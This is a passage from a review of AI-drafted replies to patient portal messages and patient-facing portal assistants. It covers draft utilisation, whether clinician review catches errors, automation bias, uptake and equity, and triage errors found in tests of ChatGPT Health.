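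Habit is another reason clinicians pass over the drafts. Doctors who answer messages between appointments already have a quick way of doing it, often with stored phrases, and a draft has to be noticeably better to be worth a change. A few bad drafts in the first week may put a doctor off them for months. Training could help, but *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) found that fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who used AI tools, in the twelve Epic organisations surveyed by the health software research firm KLAS, agreed that they had received adequate training in handling AI-written text.

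An unused draft is not always a failure. If the woman with stomach pain and gallstones gets a phone call from her doctor that evening, she has had a better answer than any draft could give, but the draft still counts as unused. A hospital that set its staff a target of using 80% of drafts would discourage such calls. It is therefore better to investigate the utilisation rate than to treat it as a score.

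### What raised use and what didn't

Rewriting the prompt has had mixed results. Use of the drafts rose modestly at NYU as the prompts improved, but it fell in Wisconsin. Hu and colleagues describe a third case, a primary care project by Yan and colleagues, in which physicians' acceptance of drafts rose significantly after several rounds of changes to the prompt. Acceptance meant sending or editing a draft instead of rejecting it, so even a completely rewritten draft would count. Yan and colleagues started with messages from the inboxes of five physicians who were testing the tool and collected those physicians' reactions as they went, whereas the Wisconsin engineers chose the wording mainly with automatic scores.

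Giving the model more of the record looks promising, but the evidence concerns the quality of drafts, not how often clinicians use them. Colorado added the assessment and plan from the recipient's last note, and the comments suggest that this made some replies useful. English and colleagues do not report utilisation rates before and after the change. Cao and colleagues found that clinicians rated Mayo Clinic drafts, which also drew on more of the chart, above Epic's. However, a reviewer who has agreed to read 51 messages carefully works under different conditions from a doctor with 15 messages waiting at the end of the day.

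Use of the drafts rose most in Wisconsin, from under 18% to nearly 36%, when nurses were added, though extra training came at the same time. English and colleagues conclude that the software should know whether a nurse, a medical assistant or a physician will receive the message and write accordingly. This seems like the obvious next thing to try, but none of the four studies tested it.

The NYU researchers also propose writing drafts only for the messages that are likely to benefit. Suppose the software in the constructed clinic stopped drafting replies to 400 messages for which staff never used the draft. The rate would rise from 20% to 33%, although staff would use the same 200 drafts as before. They would benefit from having 400 fewer drafts to glance at, but the higher rate would not show whether they liked the tool better. A hospital that drafts selectively should report the number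 of drafts used per 1,000 messages received as well as the rate.

### Figures from 2026

The four studies all tested GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and the utilisation figures that have appeared since are mostly for other tools. Epic reports that clinicians use its Insights feature, which summarises the chart before a visit, more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. This count has no denominator, so it could reflect occasional use by many clinicians or heavy use by fewer, and it doesn't cover reply drafts. Memorial Hermann's figure of 55,000 drafted result comments also lacks a denominator, because the health system did not report how many comments clinicians wrote without the tool.

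The KLAS survey is independent of Epic, though it too sampled only Epic's customers. The most common use of AI was drafting visit notes among physicians (54%) and summarising shifts and patient stays among nurses (30%). Clinicians who used at least one AI tool were 7 percentage points more likely to agree that the EHR made them efficient, but those who already work well with the EHR are probably quicker to try its new features. Satisfaction rose with each additional tool up to four, then levelled off. Clinicians who already have a scribe, a chart summary and a drafted result comment may have less patience for reply drafts, even if the drafts have improved.

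## Does clinician review catch the errors?

When a clinician starts from a reply draft, the patient's safety depends on that clinician finding whatever is wrong with it. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it, according to Toro-Tobon's *Clinician in the loop* (2026). For reply drafts, the safety argument goes as follows:

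1. Drafts sometimes contain errors.
2. A clinician reads every draft before using it.
3. A clinician who reads a draft notices its errors.
4. A clinician who notices an error corrects it.
5. Therefore the errors do not reach patients.

Clinicians have to read the text, notice the error and correct it, and each step has to work almost every time. If each worked nine times out of ten, about 27% of errors would still get through.

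### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a tool's output, regardless of stated trust in it. A doctor who says in a survey that AI is unreliable but sends its drafts unchanged is relying on it. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician uses correct output and rejects incorrect output.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often physicians accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. They switched 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.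 These physicians were more selective, but they rejected correct advice about as often as they accepted incorrect advice.

Over-reliance can take the form of automation bias, which is accepting a wrong suggestion, or complacency, which is ceasing to check. A doctor shows automation bias if they read the draft for the woman with stomach pain, see that it blames the injection, and drop a half-formed worry about the patient's gallbladder. A doctor who has found the last thirty drafts acceptable and sends the next one after reading only the greeting is complacent. Slowing down would help the complacent doctor more. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both as problems in how people allocate attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

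### How often drafts are wrong

The best-known estimate of dangerous drafts comes from a 2023 experiment that Chen, Guevara and colleagues reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (2024). GPT-4 wrote 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists in Boston assessed 26 cases each, 156 assessments in all. In 11 of these (7.1%) the oncologist saw a risk of severe harm from the draft, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and few were wrong about the medicine itself.

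The 7% figure is a share of assessments, not of drafts as reviews often report, because two oncologists assessed 56 of the drafts. The rate is probably lower in an ordinary inbox, because cancer patients asking about symptoms are at more risk than people asking for a refill.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* reports that a Stanford physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 real drafts from late 2024 and early 2025. Half of the 100 came from drafts that an automated checker had flagged. The checker flagged only about a fifth of a larger sample, so the error rate among all drafts is probably lower than 57%. The study's list of 59 kinds of error includes lack of empathy and excessive brevity, and many errors of that sort would not endanger anyone.

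Cao and colleagues, who tested newer models, state that they did not establish clinical safety.

### Does a clinician read every draft?

The EHR's log can't show whether a clinician read a draft. Whether they read it matters only when they start their reply from it, because an unused draft can't mislead the patient.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries, estimated that they verified 70% of its output line by line. Of them, 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, but the correlation was modest (−0.31), so a clinician's stated trust is a poor guide to how much they check. These results are self-reported and concern documents, and clinicians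 may check short messages to patients more or less often.

Unneeded drafts also take clinicians' attention away from needed ones. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 80% of the messages for which NYU's software wrote drafts never got an answer.

As drafts improve, clinicians may find it harder to keep checking them carefully. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns of "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians who rarely meet an AI error become less likely to catch one. In Stanford's 2023 pilot, the average clinician started replies from about nine drafts in five weeks. At that rate, if one in 200 of those drafts were dangerous, a clinician would meet one roughly every two years.

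### Do readers notice the errors?

In the most direct test, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, for a stomach bug.

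In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians sent a reply that did not fix it, including seven to nine (35–45%) who sent the draft unedited. Only five physicians addressed a child's ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one caught all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

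Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, where some of the researchers work, has said that physicians miss such errors 75% of the time, the top of the range. He said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), "We as humans generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks."

A simulation with twenty physicians can't give a precise rate for daily practice. A doctor in a real clinic may know the child and would face the consequences of the reply, but would also have more messages and interruptions. Because every message in the simulation came with a draft, the results don't show how many of the physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without one.

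Studies of other tasks also found that clinicians accept wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience protected them only partly. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study from practice in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

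There is also good evidence that review can catch errors. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Two things probably explain the contrast with Biro's result. A person checking a dictated note can compare it with a recording or their memory of the visit, while a clinician checking a portal draft may have nothing that shows what is missing. Checking notes also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, about as long as Stanford's clinicians spent on an entire reply to a patient.

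### Do readers correct what they notice?

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors sometimes leave advice they disagree with in AI drafts. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft, or giving the model written instructions to revise its draft. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers without knowing how each had been written.

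| How the doctor answered | Answers edited | Average time per answer | Average time when the doctor edited | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | n/a | 52 seconds | n/a | 14 |
| Editing the draft | 34 of 144 | 28 seconds | 50 seconds | 7 |
| Instructing the model | 51 of 144 | 46 seconds | 85 seconds | 5 |

One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but did not change an AI draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

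Response times may explain this. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer, so doctors saved time only on the drafts they left unedited, which took about 21 seconds each. A doctor who wants to save time therefore has a reason to decide that a draft is good enough. That is harmless when two surgeons disagree about hair washing, but it would matter if they disagreed about whether a patient should come in that day.

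Chen and colleagues found that when oncologists edited language-model drafts, their replies stayed close to the drafts in content and differed clearly from what they wrote unaided. The oncologists averaged 34 words on their own, the drafts averaged 169, and the edited replies averaged 160. The drafts had more education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse than the oncologists' unaided replies. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next.

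The oncologists' agreement with one another on clinical content also rose once they had drafts, from 0.10, barely above chance, to 0.52. Chen and colleagues suspect that the physicians were adopting the model's assessment rather than using the draft to phrase their own. The drafts may instead have reminded busy doctors of things worth telling patients, and the researchers did think much of the added content was good. The study did not test whether the edited replies were safer than the unaided ones, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. Greater agreement is an improvement only when the draft is right, because several doctors who start from a draft that misses an emergency may all miss it.

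### Are patients better off than without drafts?

Multiplying Chen's 7% by Biro's two-thirds gives nearly five dangerous replies for every hundred drafts used. That is almost certainly too high, since both figures come from simulations and clinicians in live trials don't use most drafts, presumably including many of the worst. The true rate is unknown because the live trials mainly counted clicks, seconds and characters, and did not check the replies patients received for errors.

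A fair test would also count the mistakes clinicians make without AI. In Sharma's study, the doctors' own answers received twice as many harmful ratings as the edited drafts. In Chanda's, participants corrected 110 wrong decisions after seeing the AI's answer and changed 23 right ones to wrong. For questions that general medical knowledge can answer, an AI draft checked by an imperfect reviewer may well be safer than an answer from a hurried doctor working alone.

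Portal messages are harder because the answer often depends on the chart. The main problem with the draft for the woman with stomach pain is that it leaves out her gallstones and a question about how bad the pain is. A doctor writing from scratch might also overlook the gallstones but would have to decide what to ask her, a step that is easy to skip when starting from the draft.

Clinician review catches some errors, and having a model draft replies for clinicians to review may reduce errors overall for some kinds of question. But review can't guarantee that clinicians will stop every dangerous draft.

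### What a low edit rate means

Hospitals can easily count how many drafts clinicians send unchanged. Wang and Wang point out that a high number may reflect superficial review or automation bias just as easily as good drafts.

An edit rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians review drafts carefully. Staff at two clinics could each send 40% of the drafts they use unchanged, at one clinic because those drafts confirm refills and appointment times, and at the other because doctors have stopped reading past the first sentence.

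The time clinicians spend on a draft can help show whether they left it unedited because they found it acceptable or because they didn't read it. Sharma's drafts averaged 356 characters, around 60 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read. The surgeons spent about 21 seconds on the drafts they left alone, so they had time to read them and seem more likely to have found them acceptable. Doctors who send 170-word drafts after five seconds would not have had time to read them in full.

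Edits don't prove that a clinician checked the draft for errors. In Biro's simulation, for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often revise names, doses and test details in visit notes drafted by AI scribes. Clinicians can see these details in the draft, but when a draft misses an emergency, there is no text about it to correct.

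### Audits and practice drafts

Wang and Wang recommend auditing random messages as well as the riskiest ones, and suspending a tool after a serious uncorrected error even if its average results are good. They call their scheme unvalidated. Audits are slow to find rare errors. If 1% of sent replies contained a serious error, a reviewer would have to read about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take ten hours. Patients would already have received those replies, so an audit mostly protects later patients.

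Relying on staff to report problems takes less work than testing, but Ratwani considers it a weak solution. MedStar's safety reporting system lets staff indicate that AI may have been involved, but they may not connect a problem with the AI behind it. MedStar is working towards regular testing of its AI tools instead. A hospital could also repeat Biro's exercise with its own staff and its current model. Eighteen drafts would take a clinician about 80 minutes at Stanford's average time per reply, and the result would at least apply to the hospital's own drafts and staff.

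### A second model as checker

The Stanford team tested a checker that reads each draft before the clinician does, along with up to five earlier replies to similar messages. On 100 drafts labeled by the physician, it found 59 of 102 specific errors and raised 75 false alarms. It flagged about a fifth of drafts in the larger sample. If a clinician spent an extra 30 seconds on each flagged draft, that would add an average of six seconds per draft, enough to cancel the roughly five seconds per draft that NYU's staff saved.

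Such checkers have more trouble with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges pairs of visit notes, one correct and one with a planted error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50–63% of the time, where chance is 50%. By contrast, Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

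The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the visit and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the good ones. For the woman with stomach pain, such a checker could list the gallstones from her chart and flag that the draft omits them. It could not list how bad her pain is, because she never said. Someone would have to specify which questions a message about stomach pain requires.

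### Showing sources

Another remedy is to show the clinician where each statement in the draft came from. Physicians in Chanda's study did better overall with sources in view, answering 82.6% correctly, up from 70.8%. But they were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. In cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been to harder questions.

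In two studies, explanations also did not fully protect clinicians from biased AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers.

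A link to the patient's own chart may work better than a medical citation, because a doctor can check "last dose increase: two weeks ago" at a glance. None of these studies tested this. Opening two sources for 15 seconds each would take half a minute, which is more time than drafts saved in any of the live trials. A link can also only support what the draft mentions, so it would not lead the doctor to the gallstones.

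### Withholding drafts for risky messages

Since most of the harmful drafts in Chen's study got the urgency wrong, a hospital could stop using the model to draft replies to messages that report new or worsening symptoms. The drawbacks would be minor. Clinicians would lose the few seconds a draft saves, and physicians save the least time on these messages. They would also lose useful additions, such as advice on what to do if the pain gets worse.

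Risky messages are hard to recognise. Software that rated each message's urgency could repeat the draft's mistake, since the model that wrote the reply misidentified the child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. A cruder rule, such as withholding the draft whenever a message mentions a current symptom, would miss fewer emergencies but also withhold many harmless drafts. The live trials did not compare the two approaches.

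A milder version would show the draft only after the clinician had chosen how soon the patient needs care: today, this week or no visit. This would take a few seconds, and the clinician would make a judgement before the model's text could influence it. The physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, so the delay would at best reduce the problem. But it would make the doctor consider how urgent the message from the woman with stomach pain is before a draft reassures them both.

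## Usability and uptake among patients

Nobody reviews a portal assistant's answer before the patient reads it. Four separate outcomes then matter: whether the patient finds the tool easy to use, feels informed, has understood correctly, and uses the tool again.

Suppose a woman with stomach pain opens her lipase result and asks the assistant what it means. The tool is easy to use, and within seconds she gets a clear paragraph saying that her level is a little above normal. She closes the app feeling that she understands her condition. But if she has concluded that a small rise means she can ignore the pain, a questionnaire about ease or satisfaction would not detect the misunderstanding. She may also never use the assistant again, either because it let her down or because she had no more questions.

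### The UC San Diego study

The best evidence on ease of use comes from UC San Diego, where Tai-Seale and colleagues had volunteers question a GPT-4.1 assistant about their own results in a test copy of MyChart in July and August 2025. They invited adults through the portal, clinic flyers, a patient advisory council and messages to health system employees. Of the 211 people who consented, 131 completed the survey.

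The average score on the System Usability Scale, which is not a percentage, was 81.0, well above the general average of about 68. Half of the scale's statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and half are unfavourable, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Someone who chose "agree" for every favourable statement and "disagree" for every unfavourable one would score 75, so the average participant was slightly more positive than that. Individual scores varied a good deal (standard deviation 16.1), and perhaps one participant in five gave the assistant a score below the general average of about 68.

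Of 130 people, 100 (76.9%) said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to use the assistant again, and the mean rating was 4.1 out of 5. The net promoter score, a measure the Colorado study also used for reply drafts, was 43.9. Eighty people rated their likelihood of recommending the assistant at 9 or 10 out of 10, 27 rated it 7 or 8, and 23 rated it 6 or less. The formula treats a 7 or an 8 as neutral, though most people would probably consider an 8 a good mark.

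These results are good, but the main reason to discount them is that the participants were volunteers. Their average age was 60, 82% had a college degree, and they had an average of 13 diagnoses on their problem lists. They were older and sicker than the health system's other primary care portal users, and a larger share were women. People who accept an invitation to try a new AI tool are also likely to enjoy trying it. The 80 people who consented but did not complete the survey are a smaller concern, because even if all of them had said they would not use the assistant again, 47% of everyone who consented would still have been very or extremely likely to. No similar calculation can account for the people who ignored the invitation.

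The setting was also easier than real life. Participants could choose a result from years ago that their doctor had already explained, and Tai-Seale and colleagues did not separate old results from new ones. A worried patient with a new scan report may find the same assistant harder to use, or far more valuable. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the 81 is due to the assistant and how much to MyChart, which these patients already knew. Three of the listed author affiliations are with Epic, which makes the product.

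The survey measured how easy participants found the assistant to use and whether they intended to use it again. It did not test whether they understood their results, and because the assistant's answers were not systematically checked, some satisfied participants could have received wrong ones. The survey also could not show whether participants who intended to use the assistant again would do so.

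### Feeling informed and understanding correctly

Most studies on this subject measure understanding only by asking patients whether they understood. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies and found that only 12 used objective measures of comprehension or behaviour. Research on AI-written text has the same gap. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* combines 38 studies in which models rewrote scan reports, and its main outcomes are people's ratings and scores from readability formulas.

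Readability formulas can miss a large difference in understanding. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, had GPT-4 rewrite an invented Italian hospital letter in 2023. The two versions were about equally hard by the standard Italian formula, which scores a text by the length of its words and sentences. Yet among 341 adults recruited online, the median score on a five-point quiz was 4 for readers of the AI version and 2 for readers of the original. The rewritten letter explained more and had a clearer order, which the formula does not measure.

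The Turin study also shows that patients' confidence does not always match their understanding. Readers of the AI letter agreed much more strongly that they could follow the instructions without asking anyone, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 2 in the other group. But they were not significantly better at identifying the date of the follow-up appointment, which is one of the instructions a patient most needs to get right. Most people in both groups may have found the date, which would have left little room for improvement. The researchers assigned letters by whether a participant's age was odd or even, and about a quarter of participants dropped out before finishing the quiz, but neither problem easily explains such a wide gap in total scores.

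The gain was much smaller with a newer model and better-educated readers. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 paid online participants to read either a radiologist's report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. The simplified version raised the average quiz score from 5.61 to 5.78 out of 7, or about one extra correct answer for every six readers. Most participants had a degree and did well on the original report, so there was little room for improvement.

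Anxiety was nearly the same in both groups (3.24 and 3.23). Across all participants, those who understood the report better were slightly more anxious, though the correlation was weak (0.18). The participants were reading about a stranger's scan, and people reading about their own would presumably worry more. Still, these findings count against the common assumption that jargon is the main thing that frightens patients.

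All of these experiments used fixed text. A portal assistant can answer follow-up questions, which should help, but only if patients notice what they have not understood.

### Do explanations reduce messages?

Hospitals hope that patients who understand their results will write to the clinic less often. In 2024, Vanderbilt tested a simpler version of this idea on a very large scale, using standard explanations instead of a language model (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025, *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*). Health-literacy experts wrote an explanation for each of the common tests that prompted the most messages. From 7 August, patients who opened one of these results also saw what the test measures, a basic interpretation with a graphic, and a note that the clinical team would contact them if the result was a concern.

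The study covered 205,139 patients, who viewed 829,902 results that year. Before the change, patients sent a new message within 24 hours for 17.5% of the results they viewed. Afterwards they did so for 17.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Weekly messages went from about 2,769 to 2,754.

For tests ordered in primary care, messages fell significantly, by 0.8 percentage points, or one fewer message for every 125 results that patients viewed. Primary care accounted for about a fifth of viewed results, so this amounts to roughly 26 fewer messages a week across the health system. Messages rose by 2.1 points after normal results from a mixed group of infection and antibody tests. A single text had to cover all of those tests, and Steitz and colleagues suspect it confused people who had expected plain reassurance. The texts also discouraged patients from phoning, which may have led some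 to write instead.

The effect was so small partly because many of the messages probably had nothing to do with the result. Patients also wrote within 24 hours of 6.8% of the results they never opened. Some patients who write about a result already understand it. Lustria and colleagues found that patients often contact the clinic to confirm that a clinician has seen the result. The Vanderbilt note promised that someone would follow up if necessary, but it made little difference.

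A portal assistant could prompt fewer follow-up questions than a standard text because it answers the question the patient asked and can take the rest of the record into account. It could also prompt more, as AI-drafted result comments did for one clinician at Stanford, who cut back on them for that reason. Nobody has published a comparable count of clinical messages before and after a hospital introduced a portal assistant.

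The reductions that hospitals report are in billing messages. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had 58% fewer billing messages to customer service with Emmie, according to HIT Consultant's *Epic Unveils ‘Agent Factory’ and Custom Foundation Models at HIMSS 2026* (2026). Community Health Network went live in July 2026 and by the following month reported 73% fewer billing-related in-basket messages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The hospital's software usually contains the complete answer to a billing question, and the patient can pay on the spot. A patient with stomach pain needs someone to judge how ill she is, so the billing figures are a poor guide to what will happen to doctors' inboxes. At Sutter Health, the billing assistant is also a separate tool from the Emmie that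 answers medical questions.

### How many patients use the assistants

Monthly uptake is the share of patients logging in to the portal who ask the assistant a question. The health systems that launched assistants in 2026 have not announced the figures needed to calculate it.

| Health system | Who can use the assistant | What it has announced about use |
|---|---|---|
| Sutter Health (Emmie) | All portal patients, after a test group of fewer than 100 | No number of users |
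| Reid Health (Emmie) | Patients who switch on preview features | No number of users |
| Hartford HealthCare (PatientGPT) | Adults in Connecticut, by invitation | Nearly 400 conversations in the pilot |
| Community Health Network (Emmie) | Portal patients since July 2026 | Fewer billing messages |
| Atlantic Health (PatientGPT) | New Jersey patients, in stages since August 2026 | No number of users |

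Hartford's numbers are the easiest to misread because they don't show how many patients use the assistant. HealthTech reports that Hartford is on track to invite more than a million adults, but invitations cost the hospital almost nothing and patients can ignore them. The 400 pilot conversations are real use, but one person can have several. Hartford probably has better figures already, since Palmer describes plans to study each batch of about 1,000 new conversations and report regularly to the hospital's AI governance board.

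Sutter Health reports in *How Digital Health is Driving the Future of Patient Care* that 1.2 million people use its portal each month, but it does not report how many use Emmie. If 1% of them did, Emmie would have 12,000 users a month, so a large user count could still mean low uptake. On the same page, Sutter says more than 300,000 people have used a chat assistant, but it lists this tool with its telephone and text services, and the tool appears to be separate from Emmie.

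Muhammad Siddiqui, Reid's chief digital officer, told Palmer in April, "I don't really have any data." The first employees had gotten access only a week earlier. Even a later count would be a poor measure of demand, because the patients who turn on preview features are probably the portal's most confident users.

Portal assistants compete with the chatbots patients already have on their phones. EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance* forecasts that 46.1 million people in the United States, or 13.6% of the population, will use generative AI for health at least monthly in 2026, mostly through general products such as ChatGPT. A hospital could use that forecast as a rough benchmark for its own assistant.

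Low uptake would also limit any effect on clinicians' work. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients use the assistant and it answers a third of the questions they would otherwise have sent to clinicians. If these patients previously wrote as often as everyone else, the number of messages the clinic receives would fall by less than 2%.

Little is known about what patients ask. In the only published breakdown, from Hartford, about a third of conversations in early testing concerned the patient's own symptoms. That is a large share for a tool that hospitals often present as a way to understand records. The share probably differs between assistants; the limits on Sutter's Emmie, for example, may discourage such questions. Reid Health lists examples such as "What does this test result mean?", but these are the hospital's suggestions rather than a record of use.

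Repeat use is harder to interpret than first use. A patient who asked the assistant about one blood test, understood the answer and had no more tests that year had no reason to use it again. A fairer measure would be the share of first-time users who use the assistant again when their next result arrives.

### Whom the assistants reach

An assistant inside the portal can help only people who open the portal. Steitz and colleagues counted the results that patients never viewed, although they did not set out to study who opens the portal. The shares below are those counts divided by each group's total. Overall, patients never viewed 18% of results.

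| Group | Results never opened | Comparison group | Results never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | 73% | Commercial insurance | 12% |
| Preferred language Spanish | 33% | Preferred language English | 18% |
| Preferred language neither English nor Spanish | 42% | Preferred language English | 18% |
| Black | 31% | White | 16% |
| Aged 85 or over | 33% | Aged 18 to 34 | 14% |

These shares are not adjusted for one another, and some patients who never opened a result will have heard it by phone. They also cover only results released through Vanderbilt's portal, which leaves out anyone without an account. The pattern also appears outside Vanderbilt. Lustria and colleagues cite a study of about 44,000 cancer patients in which 33% of Black patients viewed their laboratory results online, compared with 51% of White patients and 58% of Asian patients. In another study they cite, people who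 did not use a hospital's portal were more often Black, Hispanic, male or on public insurance.

A better assistant would not help most patients who don't log in to the portal unless something else brought them there first. For patients who do log in, language can also be an obstacle. Reid launched Emmie in English only, although such models can write in many languages. A hospital has good reasons to test each language before offering it, because a mistake in Spanish could harm a patient as much as one in English. But until it offers other languages, the assistant widens the gap between patients who read English and those who don't.

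Simpler wording only partly helps patients with low health literacy, who have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. In the Turin study, the median score with the original letter was 3 for people with a health care background and 1 for everyone else. With the AI version, the medians were 4 and 3.5, but readers with more education and better health literacy still scored higher. A conversational assistant, unlike a letter, also requires patients to know what to ask. The UC San Diego volunteer who asked how worried to be about polyps did not ask about follow-up, despite probably being better educated than most patients.

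Many patients get help from a relative. Some relatives have proxy access, which gives them their own login and permission to see the patient's record. Other families share a password. If a daughter logs in as her 85-year-old father, the software cannot detect it and may address her as though she had his symptoms. The hospital's statistics will also attribute her ease with AI to him. A parent asking about a child can cause the opposite mix-up. TechTarget reports an Epic director's example of a father who asks Emmie about his son's pink eye. If the father is logged in to his own account, the answer draws on his record, which does not include his son's allergies.

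One encouraging result of the UC San Diego study was that participants without a college degree were more willing to use the assistant again than those with one, by 0.48 points on the five-point scale, after adjustment for age, sex and number of diagnoses. Willingness also rose by about 0.17 points for every ten additional diagnoses. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the assistant may be most valuable to patients who have more trouble interpreting results. That makes sense, since patients with a degree are more likely to have other ways to find out what their results mean.

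The evidence for a difference by education is weak. Only about 23 of the 131 participants had no degree, and the plausible range for the difference runs from 0.02 points to nearly a full point. The researchers tested four characteristics against three outcomes, and one of those twelve comparisons could easily reach significance by chance. Education made no difference to how easy people found the assistant or how strongly they would recommend it. People without degrees who volunteer to test AI software may also not be typical of that group.

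Larger studies could settle the question, but most existing ones do not address it. Steitz and colleagues had data on every patient's race, language, age and insurance, but did not design their analysis to compare the effect between groups. The UC San Diego analysis did not include language or health literacy. None of the hospitals in the uptake table has reported use by age, language or insurance, although hospitals normally keep all three in the record that the assistant reads.

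## Safety when the assistant answers patients directly

ECRI, a nonprofit that researches patient safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports ECRI's objection that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products are neither designed nor regulated for health care and sometimes give dangerous answers. Hospitals argue that the portal assistant is safer because it can see the patient's chart and hand the patient over to staff, and because the hospital monitors it and is accountable for its mistakes.

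Under-triage is the most important error. A clumsy explanation of a cholesterol result does little harm, but if the assistant tells a patient with an inflamed pancreas to wait a few days, the patient may become much sicker. No clinician reads the answer before the patient does, so any safeguard has to work inside the software or after the patient has read the advice.

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

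The best-known evidence against public chatbots is a test of ChatGPT Health, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched the product. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the hospital's researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios in 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians set the correct urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team then ran each scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions, varying details such as the patient's race, insurance status, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

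The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Alerts directing users to the 988 suicide and crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described a specific plan to harm themselves.

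The 960 interactions are 60 scenarios repeated 16 times. Repetition shows how consistent the tool is but adds no new illnesses, so the 52% is based only on the scenarios among the 60 that were emergencies. If 15 were emergencies, one scenario that the tool always got wrong would account for nearly seven percentage points.

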